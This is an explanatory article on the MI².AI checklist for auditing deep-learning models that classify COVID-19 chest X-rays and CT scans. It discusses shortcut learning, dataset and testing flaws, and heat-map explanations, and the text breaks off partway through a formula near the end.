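# The MI².AI checklist for responsible deep learning on COVID-19 medical images

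## Which papers the study reviewed, and how

The MI².AI checklist has 22 questions for people who build or evaluate neural networks that read medical images of the lungs. Six researchers in Warsaw wrote it in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, after reading 25 papers about networks that detect the disease or grade its severity in chest X-rays and CT scans. All 25 papers also tried to explain, after training, which parts of an image drove a model's prediction. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (Hryniewska, Bombiński and colleagues, 2020) reports mistakes in how the images were collected, in how the models were developed and in the explanations. The researchers turned those mistakes into questions that a developer can work through before anyone relies on a model.

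### Why chest images looked useful in 2020

The standard test for COVID-19 is RT-PCR, in which a laboratory copies any viral genetic material in a patient's sample until there is enough to detect. Taking the sample is quick, but in 2020 the result took several hours to several days, and the patient had to stay isolated in the meantime. The test also missed many infections because of sampling errors or too little virus. Hryniewska and colleagues cite two studies that put its sensitivity, the share of infected people the test detects, at 71% and 69%. Some patients needed two or more tests.

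Chest imaging looked like a way to avoid the wait, since an X-ray takes about 15 seconds and a computed tomography (CT) scan a little over 20 minutes. A chest X-ray is a single flat picture in which the ribs, heart and lungs overlap. CT combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a stack of cross-sections, so a radiologist can see the lung tissue unobstructed. X-ray machines are cheaper and more common than CT scanners, they expose the patient to less radiation, and staff can wheel a portable one into an isolation room. But severity is hard to judge on an X-ray. On CT, hazy patches called ground-glass opacities appear before denser areas called consolidation, which helps radiologists judge how far the disease has progressed.

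One early study reported a sensitivity of 98% for CT, but pooled estimates were lower. *A systematic review and meta-analysis comparing the diagnostic accuracy of initial RT-PCR* (Mair, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) combined 11 studies in which 1,834 patients had both CT and RT-PCR, and found a sensitivity of 91% for CT. CT did worse on people without the disease. *A meta-analysis of accuracy and sensitivity of chest CT and RT-PCR*, which covers 60 studies from the first months of the pandemic, found a specificity of only 46%, meaning that CT flagged more than half of the patients whom PCR had cleared. Some of them may have had infections that PCR missed, but other viral pneumonias also look much like COVID-19 on a scan. For X-rays, false-positive rates ranged from 11% to 89% in the studies summarised in *Screening, Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests for COVID-19*.

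China's National Health Commission made chest CT a diagnostic criterion in the fifth edition of its treatment programme and removed it in the sixth, according to *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19*. *A Literature Review on the Relative Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest CT Scans* (Al-Momani, 2024) reports that no professional medical body recommends CT for early detection.

In mid-2020 much of this was still unsettled, and software had an obvious use. A laboratory assistant can process many samples at once, but a radiology technician images one patient at a time, and a radiologist then has to read every image. A neural network that read the images would shorten the wait.

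### What a network learns, and what a shortcut is

Developers don't write the rules for such a network themselves. They collect images with labels ("COVID-19", "healthy"), and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then test the network on images they held back, which usually come from the same collection as the training images. A good score means that the network has found a rule that works on that collection, which may not be the rule the developers had in mind.

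In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on the toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind correctly, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of picture, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing a network on more pictures of that kind cannot show which of these rules it uses.

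In medical imaging, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with the disease. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that scanner quirks, differences between patient groups and hospital routines can also act as shortcuts. The usual check is an external test, on images from a source that the developers did not use in training.

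Some shortcuts are less arbitrary than a metal token. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can seem to detect collapsed lungs when it is only detecting drains, and so finds patients who are already being treated. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an older network with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In MedCLIP, a newer model that learned from both medical images and text, they measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of the shortcut in how confidence rose in the model's later layers. They acknowledge that wrong labels weaken their evidence. Of five images they inspected by eye, three contained a drain but were labelled as having none.

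Developers can also use explanations to look for shortcuts, without needing images from a second hospital. The most familiar kind is the heat map, which colours the image so that the most influential areas are brightest. If the brightest area is over a metal token, the model is relying on a shortcut. An audit examines what a model or dataset relies on, beyond the accuracy score, and the Warsaw team audited other people's published work.

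### The authors

Four of the six authors are machine-learning or computing researchers and two are radiologists. Weronika Hryniewska, Paulina Tomaszewska and Artur Przelaskowski worked at the Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science of Warsaw University of Technology. Przemysław Biecek worked both there and at the University of Warsaw. Przemysław Bombiński and Patryk Szatkowski worked in the Department of Pediatric Radiology at the Medical University of Warsaw. Biecek founded the research group MI² in 2016 and leads it. The group's web page, *The Team*, lists Hryniewska (now Hryniewska-Guzik) and Tomaszewska as members and the two radiologists as collaborators, but does not list Przelaskowski.

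*Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* first appeared as a preprint on 11 December 2020, and a revised third version followed on 23 April 2021. *Pattern Recognition* published the study in 2021, in volume 118.

### The search and what it favours

The team searched seven databases between 1 and 14 August 2020: arXiv, IEEE, Google Scholar, PubMed, Science Direct, Scopus and Web of Science. A paper had to match both a keyword for the type of image ("X-ray", "radiography", "CT" or "computed tomography") and a pairing of "COVID-19" with a term for explanation, such as "XAI" (explainable artificial intelligence), "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent". Any paper in English could qualify, including preprints.

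The team found 27 papers in the databases and four more through references. It dropped six of these 31 for being off topic or containing no explanations, which left 25. On 26 February 2021 the team checked which of the preprints had since been published in peer-reviewed journals and reread those for changes. By then 12 of the 25 were journal articles and 13 were still preprints.

Most of the 25 papers describe classifiers, but the classes differ considerably. Twelve papers include a task that separates COVID-19 from everything else. Nine include one with three classes, which are no pneumonia, other pneumonia and COVID-19, and a few papers use four or five classes. Accuracy figures from such different tasks are not comparable. Two papers grade severity. In one of these, each lung is divided into four parts, and each part that contains a lesion adds one point. A total of 1 or 2 counts as mild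 and 6 to 8 as severe. Another network has 18 outputs for separate findings, such as consolidation or a fracture. Hryniewska and colleagues liked that design because a radiologist can check the explanation for each finding against the lesion it is supposed to show.

They also call their sample large enough to be representative, which is hard to accept. It is 25 papers from a two-week search, which would have missed a paper full of heat maps if the paper did not use one of the chosen terms. The sample also leans towards more diligent authors. The team describes the 25 as the most advanced papers, by people who "made extra effort" to add explanations. If that is right, the rest of the field probably did worse, and the flaws found in these papers understate the problem.

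Explanations did not necessarily take much effort to add. The Warsaw team notes that heat maps are easy to produce, and only 7 of the 25 studies had involved radiologists. Explanations are still not a reliable sign of careful testing. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review from July 2026, includes a COVID-19 model with heat maps and 99.77% accuracy on CT that had not been prospectively validated at an outside hospital. The Warsaw sample is good evidence of the problems that occur in such papers, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

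### The 22 questions

The checklist has six groups of questions, including one on augmentation and one on transfer learning. Augmentation means making extra training images by altering existing ones, for example by rotating them. Transfer learning means adjusting a network already trained on other images to suit the new task. Each question is marked D if it is to be discussed with a model developer, or R if it is to be discussed with a radiologist or another specialist in the field.

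| Group | D | R | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data resources | 4 | 4 | Do the labels separate images of children from images of adults? |
| Image preprocessing | 2 | 0 | Did the developers remove captions and other artefacts? |
| Data augmentation | 2 | 1 | Are the lungs still complete after the alteration? |
| Transfer learning | 2 | 0 | Did the original network train on similar images? |
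| Model performance | 2 | 0 | Did the developers test on a different database? |
| Quality of explanations | 0 | 5 | Do the explanations accurately mark the lesions? |

That makes 12 questions for developers and 10 for radiologists. All five questions about explanations went to the radiologists, so a developer working alone cannot complete the checklist.

The possible answers are Y, N, "?" where a paper gives no information, and "n/a" where a question does not apply. A question mark after a letter ("Y?") means "probably". Good work may get a "?" because the authors forgot to describe it. A "Y" is usually a good result, but two of the questions about explanations ask whether a fault is present (for example, whether the software has mistaken other organs for lungs), and there "Y" is a bad result. The total number of Ys would therefore be meaningless as a score, and Hryniewska and colleagues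 do not calculate it.

The researchers applied the eight data questions to 15 image collections and the other 14 questions to the 12 journal articles. They left out the 13 preprints because the text might still change. The answers on explanations have many gaps because most of the articles print few or no images that a radiologist could assess. They also put the checklist in an online repository, where they hoped other researchers would develop it further.

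### A larger review of the same research

In 2021 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a much larger review of machine learning for COVID-19 images, by another team of clinicians and algorithm developers. They covered papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 and found 2,212. After removing duplicates and reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, they had 320 left. They did not consider explanations when selecting papers. To pass the final screening, a deep-learning paper had to meet eight mandatory items of an existing reporting checklist, so that others could reproduce the work, and a paper using older methods had to reach a minimum quality score. Only 62 papers passed, and the reviewers examined those in detail. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in method, underlying biases or both.

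Both teams' samples should have been better than average, because one contained papers that explained their models and the other contained papers that documented them. Both teams still found serious problems, many of them the same. In the larger review, 48 of the 62 papers had only an internal test, on images from the same source as the training data. The Warsaw team found no test on a different database in 10 of its 12 articles. The two sets of findings are not fully independent, since the searches overlapped in time and in some of their databases and may well have picked up some of the same papers.

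Both teams also distrusted the public image collections. Most of these had converted their images from DICOM, the standard medical format, which keeps the full range of grey values and the record of how a technician took the image. Sixteen of the 62 papers in the larger review used pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as a comparison group, often without mentioning the age. A network can then score well on COVID-19 cases in adults just by distinguishing adults from children. The reviewers also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. The researchers could still tell which of two popular collections an image came from, with scores between 0.92 and almost 1 on the scale described above, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with a score of 0.68.

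The two teams emphasized different aspects of explaining a model's predictions. The larger review recommends that developers show how their models reach a prediction, for example with a map laid over the image, and treats this as necessary before clinics adopt a model. Hryniewska and colleagues in Warsaw had examined such maps with radiologists, and wrote that explanations are "just an illusion of validation" without a radiologist's judgement.

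## Flaws in the images, the training and the testing

The first 17 of the 22 questions cover collecting and preparing images, then training and testing a network, all of which come before any explanation. The table below paraphrases each question and gives the flaw behind it. The last column shows how many collections (first eight rows) or journal articles (the rest) passed, counted from the answers that Hryniewska and colleagues printed in the third version of their preprint. "Probably yes" counts as a pass. The totals exclude cases where a question does not apply but include cases with no information, so a low count can reflect missing information as well as mistakes.

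| Group | Question | Flaw behind it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the images and their records good enough for diagnosis? | Conversion from DICOM loses grey values and records | 2 of 15 |
| Data | Did the curators reject blurred, dark or overexposed images? | Poor images hide lesions | 2 of 14 |
| Data | Is there a balance of sexes and ages? | Anatomy varies with both | 6 of 15 |
| Data | Is there only one type of image? | Some sets mix CT with X-rays, or different projections | 10 of 15 |
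| Data | Do CT images use the lung window? | Other settings hide lung tissue | 0 of 1 |
| Data | Do the labels separate children from adults? | Children's chests look different | 5 of 15 |
| Data | Are the disease labels correct? | Some labels are wrong or incomplete | 4 of 15 |
| Data | Does every X-ray come with its projection? | Projection goes with severity | 8 of 14 |
| Preprocessing | Does the paper describe it? | Nobody can repeat unknown steps | 11 of 12 |
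| Preprocessing | Did the developers remove captions and other artefacts? | A caption can become a shortcut | 5 of 10 |
| Augmentation | Are the lungs still complete? | Rotation or cropping can cut off lesions | 2 of 10 |
| Augmentation | Are lung structures visible after brightness or contrast changes? | Strong changes wash out faint lesions | 1 of 5 |
| Augmentation | Are all the alterations sensible? | Some produce impossible or very rare anatomy | 4 of 10 |
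| Transfer learning | Does the paper describe it? | Nobody can judge an unknown starting point | 9 of 9 |
| Transfer learning | Did the original network train on similar images? | Photographs differ from scans | 1 of 9 |
| Performance | Does the paper report a few recommended metrics? | One figure can hide failures | 12 of 12 |
| Performance | Did the developers test on a different database? | Shortcuts survive an internal test | 2 of 12 |

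### What a JPEG loses

A CT scanner measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. A screen cannot usefully show the whole range at once, so a radiologist chooses a window, defined by its middle value (the level) and its total range (the width). The lung window has a level of −600 and a width of 1,500, so it runs from −1,350 to +150. Values below that range appear black and values above it white, which leaves the greys for lung tissue. In a window meant for soft tissue or bone, the lungs are almost uniformly black, and a hazy ground-glass patch can be invisible.

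A DICOM file can hold 16 bits per pixel, or 65,536 grey values, so anyone who opens it can choose another window. The 8-bit JPEG and PNG files in most public collections hold only 256 values, and their window is already fixed. If someone saved the scan in the wrong window, no later processing can recover the lung detail. Hryniewska and colleagues found images saved this way in three of the papers. The only CT collection they scored, 349 images taken from articles, failed the checklist question on this problem.

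Five of the listed collections offer DICOM images, but only the one from Brescia includes COVID-19 patients. Two collections passed the check for diagnostic quality, but neither would have helped a developer much. The one from the US National Library of Medicine has no COVID-19 cases, and the other has 48, in JPEG and PNG. It's hard to see why the second got a "probably yes" when the University of Montreal's collection got a "probably no", since the Montreal images are in the same formats and come with more clinical information.

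In some of the listed collections, file format or compression differs between normal and diseased images, a problem that none of the 17 questions covers. In one collection of X-rays, the normal images have a JPEG quality setting of 95 and the pneumonia images a setting of 75. In the CT collection, the COVID-19 images are PNG files and the normal ones are JPEGs. JPEG compression leaves faint traces in an image, so a network could learn to recognise those traces and score well without using the lungs at all.

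### Projection, labels and age

In a back-to-front (PA) X-ray, the patient stands with the heart close to the detector, so it appears at roughly its true size. In a front-to-back (AP) X-ray, the heart is further from the detector. Because the beam spreads out, the heart casts a larger shadow, which can look like an enlarged heart. Hospitals mostly use AP for patients who are too ill to stand, often in intensive care. A network that grades severity could therefore score well just by responding to how large the heart looks.

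Hospitals can't give up AP images, so Hryniewska and colleagues ask only that curators record the projection and that developers check for bias. The Spanish collection COVIDGR avoids the problem by using only PA images from one type of equipment, but this leaves out patients who could not stand. It has 426 images from patients with a positive PCR test within 24 hours of the X-ray, and 426 negative ones.

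Wrong labels are harder to fix. Some collections label diseased lungs as normal or normal lungs as diseased, and others give the wrong disease. A single label can also be too narrow. Pneumonia can appear as consolidation, and the same image may show fluid around the lung or a partly collapsed lung, which can be a sign of a tumour. The Warsaw team wants radiologists to check the labels and suggests that they might reject images with several findings. Rejecting those images seems unwise, because patients often have more than one thing wrong with them, and a test without such patients would overstate the network's performance.

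Two usable collections can make a bad dataset when combined, as in the mix of children and adults that the larger review criticised. One popular collection has 5,863 X-rays, normal or with pneumonia, from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, all of children aged one to five. Five of the 25 papers used it, and all five also used the Montreal collection, the most common source of COVID-19 images. If a developer adds COVID-19 images of adults from elsewhere to the Guangzhou images, every COVID-19 image shows an adult and every other image shows a small child. Children often have their hands above their heads in an X-ray, and their bones and hearts have different shapes from those of adults, so the network can use these signs of age as a shortcut.

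An internal test would not reveal this, and accuracy would be high until the network had to classify a healthy adult's X-ray. The network would still need another rule to separate healthy children from children with pneumonia. Hryniewska and colleagues did not test whether any of the five models worked this way, so this is a risk rather than a finding. The difference between children's and adults' X-rays matters enough that *From Adults to Children* (2026) sets up a benchmark for it, in which models are trained on adults' X-rays and tested on children's.

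The Guangzhou collection meets the checklist item on separating children from adults because its description gives the ages. The flaw appears only when a developer combines the collection with other images, but the researchers scored each collection separately. Developers would do better to check this item for each class in their final training set.

### How few COVID-19 images there were

The median number of COVID-19 images was 250. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), the preprint of the larger review of COVID-19 models, treated fewer than 500 as a high risk of bias. The public images also included too few mild and moderate cases. Severe cases are easier to recognise, so a model can perform better on these images than it would in a clinic. COVIDGR is unusual because it includes 76 patients who had a positive PCR test but a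 normal-looking X-ray.

Hryniewska and colleagues measure class balance with a simple formula:

COVID-19 images ÷ all images × number of classes

A result of 1 means that COVID-19 has an equal share of the images. COVID-Net, one of the best-known models of the time, had 358 COVID-19 images out of 13,975, in three classes. That gives 358 ÷ 13,975 × 3 ≈ 0.08, or about a thirteenth of an equal share. If the test images had the same proportions, a program that never reported COVID-19 would be right 97% of the time about whether a patient had it, but would miss every patient who did.

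Across the papers, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to more than 2. Developers can compensate for an imbalance by showing the network the rare images more often, dropping some of the common ones, or weighting errors on the rare class more heavily in training. However, a three-class dataset in which a third of the images show COVID-19 scores 1 even if it has hardly any images of healthy lungs, or if every COVID-19 image comes from a different hospital than the rest.

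### Mirror images and colour photographs

Most papers gave too little detail about augmentation to judge it. Seven of the ten articles to which the question applied gave no information on whether augmentation had left the lungs complete. The most debatable alteration is the horizontal flip, which puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest. A few people do have their hearts on the right, but flipping makes this true of a large share of the training images. In the text, Hryniewska and colleagues allow careful use of flips, but they marked papers down for any use.

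Researchers still disagree about flipping images. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) rules out both horizontal and vertical flips. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) includes a setting that flips each image with a probability of one half, but that setting also adds blur and noise, so it can't isolate the effect of the flips. The answer probably depends on the task. Ground-glass opacities look much the same in either lung, but a network that must also detect a misplaced heart has to distinguish left from right. This evidence doesn't support a blanket ban on flips.

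The Warsaw team was even stricter about transfer learning. Developers usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, a database of more than a million colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things. The team marked the starting network as inappropriate in eight of the nine papers that used transfer learning. It recommends pretraining on large medical collections instead, such as the 377,110 chest X-rays in the MIMIC database.

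They also object to storing X-rays as colour images, because three identical channels triple the number of inputs and so add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This does add parameters, but too few to matter much. In ResNet-50, a common network with about 25.6 million parameters, only the first layer reads the channels directly, and the two extra channels add about 6,000 parameters.

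Later research gives mixed support for the objection to pretraining on photographs. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, summarises the earlier results. Pretraining on radiology images improved results on several small medical tasks, but a later analysis found that pretraining on ImageNet could match or beat it across a range of tasks. Raghu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet often had little advantage over small networks trained directly on the medical images. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports that pretraining on medical images works better than pretraining on a large general collection only if the medical images closely resemble those in the final task.

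The best argument for the Warsaw team's view is that starting from ImageNet can make a network more likely to rely on shortcuts. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks that started from ImageNet with networks that started from RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images. They used a chest X-ray dataset and a CT dataset, and examined both artificial confounders and ones already present in the data. Confounders here are misleading features that go with the label, much like shortcuts. The two kinds of network classified images about equally well, but those from ImageNet were much more prone to rely on the confounders. So an ImageNet start may be fine for accuracy but still be a poor choice for a dataset full of shortcuts, as the COVID-19 collections were. Juodelyte and colleagues recommend that people who use ImageNet run similar experiments on their own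 models, but they don't call for a ban.

### Testing on the same images

All 12 articles passed the question on metrics, mainly because it requires only "a few". The full list for a two-class model has six, including sensitivity and specificity. Almost every paper the team reviewed left out at least one recommended metric.

Most papers relied on cross-validation. The developer divides a collection into parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. This makes good use of a small collection, but every part comes from the same collection, so a shortcut in one is likely to be in all of them.

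A test on a different database may not be independent either. Fifteen of the 25 papers used the Montreal collection, and the COVID-Net team built its dataset by merging five collections. A developer who trains on one database and tests on another has to check that the two don't share images, but the checklist has no question about this. Internal testing has also persisted. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists another COVID-19 system, a combination of three networks, that reached 99% accuracy on X-rays, but only in benchmark tests.

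### Mistakes in the audit

The Warsaw team's results contradict each other in places, at least in the third version of the preprint. Hryniewska and colleagues criticise the labels in the Guangzhou and National Library of Medicine collections, but mark both as passing the question on labels. If the criticism is right, two of the 15 collections should pass, not four. One table lists four papers, including COVID-Net's, as lacking preprocessing or a description of it, but all four are counted as describing it in the final scores. If the table is right, the 11 passes could fall to seven.

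Other answers are puzzling too. One paper passes all three questions on augmentation, although the researchers record elsewhere that it used none. Another fails the question on whether the alterations were sensible, although the researchers list no flips for it. They list the COVIDGR paper as using ImageNet but give it the only "probably yes" for a suitable starting point. The table on class balance lists one paper with 3,389 COVID-19 images out of a total of 2,186. The total is probably wrong, because the printed ratio of 1.36 would fit a total of nearly 5,000.

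None of this changes the finding that ten of the 12 articles had no test on a different database. But differences of two or three passes between questions don't mean much. In *MAIC–10 brief quality checklist for publications using artificial intelligence and medical images*, Cerdá-Alberich, Solana and colleagues (2023) offer a way to check such scores. Three of them scored the same ten papers twice, four months apart, and measured how much their answers had changed. Repeating the Warsaw scoring in this way would show which answers are consistent.

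### A checklist for papers and a checklist for models

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents the updated, 44-item version of a much better-known list. In two rounds of surveys, 72 doctors, AI scientists, editors and statisticians reviewed the items. CLAIM is a guide to what a paper should report, so a paper can follow it in full and still describe a bad model. Authors should say how they altered the training images and where the starting weights came from, but CLAIM has no rule against flipping images or using ImageNet weights. They should also describe their external test or, if they had none, acknowledge and justify that limitation.

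The Warsaw scores show how much reporting and quality can differ. All nine papers that used transfer learning described it, or probably did, but only one had a starting point the team considered suitable. A 2026 review of dental AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, found a similar gap. The studies it covers met 73.3% of the CLAIM items on average, but none had an external test. Authors' own statements about compliance are also unreliable. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli examined papers that cite CLAIM and found that 59% mentioned some kind of adherence without any proof, according to the European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*.

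CLAIM covers some things that the Warsaw checklist omits. It recommends keeping all images of one patient in either the training data or the test data, since the network may otherwise be tested on lungs it was trained on. It also asks for the patients' characteristics in each part of the data. A table of these characteristics, also broken down by diagnosis, would make the age problem with the Guangzhou images obvious. The Warsaw list is more useful to someone who has the images open and can still change them, because most of its questions are about whether a choice was sound.

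CLAIM has had far more visible use than the Warsaw checklist. Its original version had 608 citations on Google Scholar by February 2024. The Warsaw team put its checklist on GitHub, but there is little sign of it in later checklists. Cerdá-Alberich and colleagues built theirs from six earlier ones, which included CLAIM but not the Warsaw checklist. They searched only PubMed, and only for papers in high-impact journals, so individual developers may well have used the Warsaw questions without appearing in that search.

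## What radiologists saw in the models' explanations

The last five questions on the checklist ask radiologists to judge a model's explanations. Most of these explanations are pictures, and what a radiologist can learn from one depends on how the software produced it.

### Hiding parts of the image

Some methods alter the image and record how the network's output changes. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the X-ray at a time and runs the network again. If the COVID-19 score drops sharply, the covered patch was important to the prediction.

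LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many patches at once. It first cuts the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then makes many copies of the image, hides a random selection of superpixels in each, and records the network's output for every copy. Finally it fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum with one weight per superpixel. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, write this last step as finding the simple model g that minimises

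L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, L measures how far g is from f, π gives more importance to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalises complexity. The software colours the superpixels with the largest positive weights green and those with the largest negative weights red.

Occlusion and LIME need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any design, including an ensemble (several networks that vote). Hryniewska and colleagues correct one of the 25 papers, which stated that nobody can explain an ensemble. The drawback of both methods is that they have to run the network many times. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) used 1,000 altered copies of each X-ray.

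Hryniewska and colleagues conclude that LIME isn't accurate enough because of its superpixels. In two of the three papers that used LIME, some large superpixels contained both lung tissue and chest wall. LIME gives each superpixel a single weight, so when one of these is green, a reader can't tell whether the network relied on the lung or the wall.

That criticism of the pictures is fair, but the fault lies in how the software divided the image, which a developer can change. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried several ways of dividing biological images and found that the areas LIME marked varied strongly with the method. Quick-Shift, LIME's default method, agreed least with the areas a human had marked.

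Two of the Warsaw authors later worked on the problem. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built a version of LIME in which the user first outlines a structure, and the software then divides the inside and outside separately, so no superpixel can cross the outline. They acknowledge that a user who overlooks a lesion won't outline it. They tried the tool on skin lesions, handwritten digits and everyday photographs, but report no results for chest X-rays.

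### Tracing signals inside the network

Other methods use the network's internal numbers. A saliency map is based on the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In large networks these gradients are very noisy. Class activation mapping (CAM) instead uses feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image the network detected a certain pattern. It works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer.

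Grad-CAM combines the two ideas and works on more designs. Twelve of the 25 papers used it, far more than used any of the other 15 techniques that Hryniewska and colleagues list. CAM and saliency maps appear in four papers each. Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. The software runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps A₁, A₂, … from the last convolutional layer, the last one that still records positions in the image.
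2. For each cell (i, j) of each feature map, it computes the gradient of y, the score for the chosen class (here, COVID-19).
3. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. It adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

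Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 3 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and appears on the heat map. A cell with values of 0 and 5 gets −1, which is set to zero. Evidence against COVID-19 therefore doesn't appear on the heat map, whereas LIME would show it in red.

The grid is coarse because ResNet-50 turns an image 224 pixels wide into feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. If the X-ray shows an area 35 centimetres wide, that square is 5 centimetres across. Enlarging the grid smooths its edges but adds no detail.

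### Four published pictures

Hryniewska and colleagues reprint four pictures as examples of "biased model explanations", with the radiologists' objections.

Ucar and Korkmaz's CAM heat map for their network, COVIDiagnosis-Net, highlights collarbones, shoulder blades and soft tissue outside the lungs. COVID-19 lesions don't occur there, so the radiologists thought the network was very likely basing its prediction on the wrong part of the image. This is the most convincing of the four cases, because a coarse map spilling over the edge of a lung would hardly explain a whole pattern of bones and soft tissue. Still, it is a single image, and the heat map doesn't show which feature the network used there. It could be a caption, the patient's posture or the exposure of the film.

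In the picture by Brunese and colleagues, a radiologist's red arrows, which were not in the training images, point to the lesions. The Grad-CAM map highlights other parts of the lungs, and the Warsaw team concludes that the model "does not take the lesions into account". The picture alone doesn't establish this, because the map may not accurately show what the network did. Someone with access to the model could run it again on the same X-ray with the lesions covered. If the score stayed the same, the team's conclusion would be much better supported.

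Albert's picture highlights the whole image, so nobody can tell which features mattered. The radiologists could only call the picture unclear. The paper also describes a different method from the one that produced it. These problems are a good reason to distrust the explanation, but the model itself could be good or bad.

The last picture comes from CoroNet, a network by Khobahi, Agarwal and Soltanalian. The X-ray is too blurred for an accurate diagnosis, and the radiologists would have had it retaken. The picture shows that at least one bad X-ray got into the data, but it doesn't show whether the model is biased, so "biased model explanation" is the wrong name for it.

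The main weakness of this part of the study is that the team judged pictures in other people's papers and didn't rerun any of the models. Most papers print only a few explanations, chosen by their authors, and Teixeira and colleagues warn that authors may pick examples that support a particular result. Since authors presumably prefer pictures that make their model look good, a good picture is weak evidence and an obviously bad one is more informative. A handful of pictures is also too few to estimate how often a model goes wrong.

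### How the articles scored

The table gives the answers for the 12 journal articles, with "probably" counted as a definite answer. The columns show good and bad results instead of yes and no because "yes" is the bad answer to the first and third questions.

| Question, in paraphrase | Good | Bad | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the segmentation mistaken other structures, such as bowel loops, for lungs? | 2 | 2 | 8 |
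| Are all the most influential areas inside the lungs? | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Do the explanations highlight artefacts, such as cables or captions? | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Do the highlighted areas agree with radiologists' opinions? | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Do the explanations accurately mark the lesions? | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 60 answers, 30 are "n/a" and two are blank, largely for lack of images to assess. The question on agreement with radiologists, arguably the most important, was answered for only two articles.

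Some answers are also hard to reconcile with the text. The article by Brunese and colleagues gets a "probably yes" for marking lesions accurately, although the team uses it as an example of a model that misses them. The article by Ucar and Korkmaz gets the same answer, despite the collarbones. The radiologists may have looked at other images in the same articles, but the study doesn't explain these discrepancies.

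Seven of the 25 teams had consulted radiologists, but only three had their explanations validated. The Warsaw team scored journal articles by two of those three, Ozturk and colleagues and Tsiknakis and colleagues. Both articles got a "no" for marking lesions accurately. The article by Tsiknakis and colleagues got the only "yes" for agreement with radiologists, so a radiologist can apparently find an explanation reasonable even when it doesn't mark the lesions accurately.

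An explanation can also be right when the prediction is wrong. Matsuyama noticed a case in which the heat map marked the lesion correctly but the network gave the wrong diagnosis. Hryniewska and colleagues, who recommend Matsuyama's discussion of heat maps as an example, suggest comparing several explanation methods in such cases. They also want the plain image printed next to the heat map, because the colours can hide the lesion the radiologist is supposed to check.

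Clinicians have since made the same complaint. Ihongbe and colleagues showed Grad-CAM and LIME explanations for pneumonia on X-rays and COVID-19 on CT to 26 clinicians, including eight radiologists. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME, but 13 said that Grad-CAM's colours made the scans harder to read. Nine were confident that the explanations were accurate and seven were not. Only four had known about such tools before. The survey didn't measure whether the highlighted areas matched the lesions, so it can't show which method is more accurate.

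### Accurate to the pixel

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their explanations "roughly indicate the infection location". Hryniewska and colleagues call this unacceptable and ask for accuracy down to the pixels that a radiologist has marked. Yet they gave the same article a plain "yes" for marking lesions accurately, so they don't seem to have applied their own standard.

Grad-CAM could not meet that standard anyway, at least on a 7 × 7 grid. The team proposes measuring the match with intersection over union, which it takes from a benchmark for models that process text:

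area in both the lesion and the highlighted region ÷ area in either

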